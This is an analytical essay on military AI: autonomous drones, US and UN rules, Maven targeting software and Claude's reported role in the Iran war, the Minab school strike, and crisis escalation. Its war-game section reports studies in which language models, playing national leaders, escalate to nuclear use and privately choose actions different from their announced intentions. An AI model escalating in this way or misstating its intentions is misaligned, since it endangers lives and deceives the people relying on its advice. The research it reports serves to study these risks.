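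It is harder to establish how widely Ukraine uses terminal guidance. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, but this includes drones that a person steers all the way to impact. The software company Auterion said in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year. That suggests large-scale use, although the figure is a supplier's delivery target and not a count of strikes. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. For example, a video can show a drone hitting a lorry, and wreckage can show that the drone carried a suitable computer, without showing whether a person chose the lorry.

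### One operator with many drones

An operator with ten drones cannot watch ten videos as closely as one. Suppose each drone requests a decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes her 30 seconds. She is then busy half the time. Each drone requires her attention 5 per cent of the time, so if the requests come at random, there is a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that while she is dealing with one drone, at least one of the other nine also requires her attention. In an attack, the requests will come close together because the drones reach the same place at the same time. If all ten requests come within one minute, she has six seconds for each.

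She can avoid this by approving the group's mission instead of each strike. She then sets the area, the type of target and the time limit, much as an air defence officer does, but the software could mistake many more things for a target in a village than in open sky. Drones running the same software may also make the same mistake, such as taking a tractor for an armoured vehicle, so agreement among ten of them is weak evidence that they are right.

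A button that stops the whole group works only while its signal gets through, so designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. If it turns back, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and if it continues, nobody can correct it. Even a short loss of control can be dangerous. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), Anna Hehir, who campaigns for binding rules on such weapons, describes a US Navy test in which a drone was out of human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

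### The American rules

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban any of these weapons. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and training and procedures for each system. It does not cover mines, although they also go off without anyone's approval.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to DefenseScoop (2026), directed the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. It also set the 90-day deadline, which ran out on 3 September, for updating the directive, and ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the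 risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. The revision was still pending in late July, and the 2023 text applies until a new one replaces it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. It also states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine looks ahead. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build autonomous systems and supply them to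 the rest of the military.

Having people monitor the AI takes planning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

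A Senate panel has approved a bill that would define human judgement more precisely. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give operators adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. Even if a system met all these requirements, an operator with six seconds per drone could still be unable to supervise it.

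### The United Nations talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Its 2021 review conference ended without agreement to start negotiations on autonomous weapons (Daily Sabah, 2021). In 2023, the parties told a group of government experts to keep working and report to the next review conference, in November 2026.

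The experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules would be binding. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the draft elements but wanted several critical additions (ICRC 2026). In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

At the conference in Geneva, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. The supporters first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then gave up that presumption. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia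 reportedly objected, but both were gone by 3:30. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years.

The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that this is still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But Russia or the United States could block that too. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) lists both, along with Israel, as opponents of binding rules, which about 100 countries supported. Diplomats interviewed by The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction in Geneva but said that the Americans had looked for a compromise, as relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The same report lists Ukraine among the states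 that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They would no longer need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind states that did not join, which might include the largest makers of autonomous weapons.

### The arguments over a ban

Most proposals for a ban would cover only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit those that directly target people or that behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. A ship could still defend itself automatically against missiles under such rules, so the need for speed in air defence is a poor argument against adopting them.

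The humanitarian case against autonomous weapons is largely that attackers using them would struggle to make the judgements the law of war requires. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The UN human rights office also worries about who would answer for an unlawful attack, and warns that armed groups and criminals could get hold of such weapons. Hehir adds that the law assesses each strike separately, so a thousand strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. A ban on autonomous weapons would not solve this problem, because it would remain even if a person approved every strike, including those on target lists made by AI.

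A drone that needs constant instructions is useless once an enemy jams its radio, and a country that gives up autonomous weapons may lose to one that keeps them. Some governments argue that existing law is enough because it already applies to these weapons, but it is unclear how a commander could meet the law's requirements without knowing what the weapon will attack. The argument about competition is stronger, though it supports a ban that rivals also accept just as much as it supports no ban. Rules could also reduce the danger of escalation between automated forces, which no country can remove alone.

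People make terrible mistakes too, and Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes one of his own in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it decide in ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His distinction fits the record of air defence reasonably well, although the sky over Iraq in 2003 was full of friendly aircraft and the Patriot mistook two of them for missiles.

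A ban would also be hard to verify, because the same weapon can operate with or without a person approving each target, as in Just Security's example of the Altius drone. An inspector who examined such a weapon might not be able to tell how its operators had used it. Records of who selected each target would help, but armies would have to keep them honestly and show them to outsiders, perhaps during a war.

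## Targeting software that proposes and officers who approve

An air defence crew has about a minute to decide because a missile is already on its way. Officers who choose buildings to bomb usually have longer, often days, and much of the time pressure comes from their own commanders, who want to hit more targets sooner. Software now lets a small staff prepare those targets. An officer still approves each strike, but she may have checked very little of what she is approving.

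### How the Maven Smart System prepares a strike

The US military's best-known software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a Pentagon contract worth $1.3 billion, according to Air Force Times. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions that define military decision support systems of this kind. The software takes in data, generates insights from it, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that follow a decision, shows many users the same picture, and connects directly to other military systems.

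Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher beside a barn. Maven takes in the image along with drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, and connects items about the same place. It uses these to suggest that the object is a launcher, that it ranks high among the commander's priorities and that certain units could hit it. An officer sees this on a display she has arranged for her job and nominates the launcher for the strike list. The software recommends a weapon that suits the target and the damage the commander wants. Once a person approves the strike, Maven automatically sends the target's details and a firing order to an artillery unit through the Army's existing fire-control system. Other headquarters can see the same record throughout, including any mistakes.

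Nobody has to retype the coordinates. Retyping is slow and causes errors, but it did make a second person look at the record.

Air strikes take longer to plan because staff also have to arrange crews, escorts and refuelling. The standard cycle takes 72 hours, and staff have recently done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which they struggle to keep consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software like Maven could shorten the cycle. They also point out that a mix-up between versions can kill civilians or friendly troops, so some of the changes that save time could also prevent mistakes.

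### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had first tried the software in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it.

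The figure compares the size of two staffs 19 years apart, and sensors and networks also improved in that time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the same result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, but a staff one-hundredth the size could still take just as long.

Neither version includes a count of wrong targets. To compare accuracy, someone would have to give both staffs the same evidence and count how many schools and farm buildings each put on the list. The smaller staff might do better, since software doesn't get tired. But it has only a hundredth of the capacity to review the same number of targets. Most of the time saved had presumably been spent on copying, formatting and telephoning, but some of it also gave people a chance to notice that a building looked odd.

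### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that AI could do in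 seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets long before, so the average doesn't show how long anyone took to approve a target. Outsiders cannot calculate the review capacity without knowing how many reviewers there were and how many hours they spent. The pace was a choice, because a commander can strike 500 targets on the first day and check the other 500 again, while a ship's crew cannot control when incoming missiles arrive. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

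Maven also contains Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, and reports differ on what Claude did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents for Maven, and thinks language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.

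Claude may have summarised the evidence for targets that other parts of Maven ranked. The figure of 1,000 is close to the number of targets struck that day, so some reports may have credited Claude with the output of the whole system. Summarising could still matter, because an officer who reads a summary instead of the source documents will not see anything it left out. There is no public evidence that officers missed information this way in Iran.

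### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Hours before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Central Command used Claude in the strikes anyway. According to Olson, the military had built Claude so deeply into its systems that replacing it would take months.

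By mid-March the government had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the Pentagon had never done to an American company before, according to Gizmodo.

Anthropic's limit on weapons would probably not have changed how the military used Maven in Iran. A contract can rule out fully autonomous weapons and still allow software to propose 1,000 targets, as long as an officer approves each one. The dispute was about removing the officer, and it didn't settle how much checking she has to do before approving a target.

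### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. US intelligence had classified the building as a naval facility. The site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls were apparently complete by 2017 and that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

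In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the database the military uses to develop targets. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry.

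The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used a satellite image that was seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the walls and the football pitch were already there by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The image may already have been seven years old when someone last reviewed the target, or it may have shown the school without anyone recognising it.

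At the end of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had by then drastically cut an office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the reduced civilian protection units never reviewed the site.

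Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target. Staff can first check the accuracy of the intelligence, an optional step called "target vetting". A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether Central Command vetted the Minab target. Somebody approved it, but public accounts do not establish who, or how long they spent on it.

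On 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts put the death toll at up to about 180. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people.

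### Human error or too much trust in AI

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, from a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed wrong, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. Unnamed officials also told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause, according to Gizmodo.

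Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with the bad data, the rush and the staff cuts, according to Bloomberg's September account. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

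These accounts are mostly consistent. People left a wrong entry uncorrected for years, and others then showed automation bias by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the entry was correct. If Palantir has described its product correctly, the staff were relying on a warning feature that did not exist. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike the company built tools to re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so such a feature was probably feasible.

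The accounts conflict on whether AI was one of the causes at all. Bloomberg's deserves more weight because its sources had worked on the investigation and spoke when it was nearly finished. But they were anonymous, and an officer under investigation has an obvious reason to blame software. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that none of the reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

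More time alone would not have been enough. The database entry listed the building as a naval facility, and an officer could have studied it for an hour without learning otherwise. She needed information from outside the file, such as a recent photograph or an internet search. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. More time lets officers check such sources, but they also need a reason to check or a rule that requires it.

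The Pentagon's own findings could settle much of this, but it does not appear to have released them by late November 2026. Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but this deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon never declared the report complete.

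Satellite images independently confirm the changes to the site. Reports of the analyst's note, the unchanged database entry and the reliance on Maven come largely from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used targeting software on a large scale in Gaza before the Iran war. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender helps identify people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an account of Lavender based on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army treated its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male, although officers knew Lavender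 was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could review 37,000 names in about 21 hours. If one name in ten was wrong, the list would include 3,700 people by mistake. Checking that each target was a man would catch the error if the software had mistaken a woman for a militant, but not if it had flagged a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone.

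The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the first account. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they say in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were likely incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. Nobody has published the records that would establish how long the reviews took, and one newspaper investigation and the accounts of a handful of anonymous officers are not enough to settle it.

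If Kahn and colleagues are right, people did decide, but they made much of the decision once for everyone on the list. Take an invented example in which software scores how likely each person is to be a militant. With a strict cut-off, 5,000 people qualify, including 250 civilians, and with a looser one, 20,000 qualify, including 3,000 civilians. A commander who chooses the looser cut-off adds 2,750 civilians to the list before any reviewer opens a file. A longer review would save them only if the reviewer had evidence the software had not used, or noticed something the software had misread.

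### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on how future officers respond to advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed a survey in which they identified aircraft. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

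Each participant saw ten aircraft and had to judge from the wings and tail, within 10 or 7 seconds, whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the participant then received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

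| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after a suggestion (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| "Baseline" switching rate (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On both of the paper's measures of switching, the cadets changed their answers about three-fifths as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well the source had been tested. On the measure that gave lower rates, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while the public's rate barely changed.

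The figures for wrong advice look small partly because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The public had less to lose by following it, because they scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and a person who is guessing may reasonably take any advice. The cadets still did better after the model allowed for practice scores, but the researchers do not claim to show that training was the reason.

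The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they "rejected" nearly 90 per cent of its correct suggestions, which is hard to believe of people who said they were excited about AI. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The 516 rounds are close to the 524 expected (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9) if every easier round with AI advice counts, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who chose the right answer at the start and kept it would then be counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

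The experiment gives some evidence that officers need not accept whatever a machine proposes, but it cannot show how they behave in war. The cadets were volunteers earning a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. They judged ten pictures in a survey that took about 12 minutes, while an officer may review targets for a whole shift with a commander waiting. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, whereas an officer using Maven may see the software's proposal first.

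The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which would make people wary. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen 500 good proposals in a row may therefore be more likely to accept a bad one than a cadet who has seen three. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a suggestion, so the experiment could not measure how often people miss a problem when the software raises no alarm. Investigators reportedly found that this kind of mistake led to the strike on Minab.

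## AI advice in crises between armed states

In a crisis between two armed states, each side is watching the other, and whatever one side's software does becomes new evidence for the other side's software. An officer reviewing a list of buildings, by contrast, can assume that the buildings will stay where they are.

Suppose a radar picks up a group of drones near a border, and the country's air defence software switches on more radars and orders launchers into position. The neighbour's warning software detects the radars and launchers, which would look much the same before an attack, and orders the neighbour's own missiles to disperse to protect them from a strike. The first country's satellites then detect missiles leaving their base. Both responses are defensive and based on accurate data. If each response takes 30 seconds, the two systems can make 40 moves in the 20 minutes it takes to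 get a president and her advisers on a call. The leaders then see real evidence of hostile preparations, but much of what they see is a reaction to their own side's machines.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described escalation spirals between states in 1976, when people still decided each response. Automation could make these spirals too fast for anyone to interrupt.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

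The best-documented case of fast systems triggering one another comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, an investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

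High-frequency trading programs were buying the contracts and selling them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep them. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a rule like this sells 3,600 in the next minute instead of 900. The rule must have looked cautious, because heavy trading normally means plenty of buyers. The timeline below combines the regulators' joint report with FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

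| Time in New York (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini falls about 5 per cent in four and a half minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
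| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fall briefly erased $862 billion from the value of American shares, according to Bloomberg data cited by ForexLive (2010). Researchers still dispute how much of the fall one seller caused. A London trader who had placed deceptive orders that day later pleaded guilty to fraud.

The pause lasted five seconds. The exchange had designed it to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each such sale lowers the price and can set off the next. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter new orders and change or cancel old ones. Few people can reconsider anything in five seconds, so many of the first new orders probably came from programs too.

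The pause applied only to the futures, while some individual shares kept falling and a few traded for a penny. A committee that advised the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused a fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause is most useful when the machines are reacting mainly to each other, but in a military crisis some of the hostility is likely to be real.

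### Whether a war could start the same way

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre uses the Flash Crash to warn of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. The difference that most worries him is that an exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, but no outside authority can make both enemies pause. A state that pauses alone may lose forces it could have saved. Missile strikes are also irreversible, whereas the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades from the afternoon of the crash.

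Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. An order reaches an exchange in a fraction of a second, but missiles take minutes to arrive and an armoured division takes days, so most forces cannot fight at the speed of their software. The trading programs could also act without human approval, which most weapons need before they fire. The danger is therefore greatest where software is already allowed to act alone, as in cyber operations, jamming and automated air defence. The most likely result is a skirmish lasting a few minutes, which leaders then have to explain to each other while each believes the other started it.

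No flash war has happened. The Flash Crash is good evidence that simple rules can amplify each other in ways their designers did not intend, but it does not show how often armies would set up the same conditions.

States also have a partial substitute for the exchange's pause. A feedback loop needs both sides to respond, so either can slow it by restricting its own systems, for example by forbidding them to fire across a border automatically. A state that does this must accept some losses that a faster response would have prevented, and competition may push states to drop such restrictions.

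### What an AI adviser would do for a leader

Leaders are more likely to use AI for advice than to let it fire weapons. If a neighbouring state dispersed 12 mobile missiles, the software would combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into one account of what had happened. It would estimate why the neighbour had dispersed them, perhaps giving a 70 per cent probability that it was preparing to attack. It would then rank the president's options, from a phone call to a strike, and predict how the neighbour would respond to each.

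Each job depends on the result of the one before. If the neighbour dispersed its missiles out of fear, the 70 per cent estimate is too high, so the AI ranks a strike too highly and predicts replies that are too aggressive. A hurried president could easily mistake the agreement between these errors for confirmation. Combining the warnings can also hide the fact that three reports came from the same faulty satellite.

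AI advice appeals to militaries partly because it is fast. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that such systems speed up commitment in ways that limit an adversary's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention". She sees this as a source of military power, but also wants people to influence the framing and thresholds in advance. Leaving an enemy no time to think is an advantage in an ordinary battle, but it may be disastrous in a nuclear crisis, where each leader needs the other to have time to back down.

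### War games with language models

Researchers have tested how language models handle such crises by having them play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models run simulated countries and scored each action by its severity. All five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused an earlier war-game design with two simple, non-technical changes and substantially reduced the escalation, so at least part of the behaviour depended on how people had set up the models.

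Neither result shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how teams drawn from 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, according to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. The models also could not account for differences between people, since describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. This is a serious weakness in an adviser whose job includes predicting how a particular foreign leader will respond.

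In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games between newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals, and both sides moved simultaneously. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

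The models chose from 30 actions, which were described to them only in words. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, battlefield use of nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic strikes at 850.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
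| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counts this as battlefield nuclear use, but an action at 850 may be only a threat, so the figure could overstate how often the models actually used the weapons. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game included random accidents that made a move more extreme than the player intended. It had chosen 725 and 950. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as choices of all-out war, which the main text contradicts.)

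No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly, and all eight actions below zero went unused. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents stepped down after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening, and forecast a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

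### From simulated choices to real advice

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A nuclear strike on the last turn could therefore win, whereas in a real war the victim might still retaliate. Some of the apparent recklessness may have been competent play. People given the same rules might also have escalated, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

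The models played leaders rather than advisers, and a model that would launch a strike as "President Alpha" might advise a real president against one. A president can ask an adviser what would change its estimate, or consult someone who disagrees with it. The percentages come from 21 games played by three models that newer ones have replaced, so they are a poor guide to any system a government might use now. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

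His result on deadlines is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the exact rates. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Tests of an AI adviser should include deadlines, because real crises have them.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he had not been certain, but he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

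Petrov doubted the alarm because of knowledge that the alarm did not include. He could also test it independently by waiting a few minutes, since real missiles would then have come within range of the radars. Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's place would simply have done what its programmers had told it to do.

Popular accounts often credit Petrov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that neither country would have launched on the evidence of a single warning system. That is plausible, though the mission had an interest in making Soviet procedures look safe. Either way, Petrov did not pass a false report to his superiors as genuine.

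His reasoning would not have worked in every false alarm. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a full-scale Soviet attack, so an officer looking for a suspiciously small strike would have found nothing wrong. American officers directly checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles.

Better software might have prevented both alarms. It could calculate the sun's position, recognise a reflection, label exercise data and immediately compare satellite and radar reports. Michael Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis. Their argument is strong for failures that engineers already understand, but weaker for new ones, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train a system on.

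Operators would still have reason to doubt alarms from a much better warning system. Suppose a hypothetical system raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. An alarm is then 1,000 times as likely to be false as real. If engineers cut false alarms to one every ten years, an alarm is still 100 times as likely to be false, and operators have less experience with false alarms.

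The improvement matters more in a crisis. In a month when the chance of attack is 1 per cent, about one in nine of the old system's alarms would be real, compared with slightly more than half of the better system's. The better system is worth having, but a president would still need other evidence before acting on its alarm, because nearly half of its alarms would be false.

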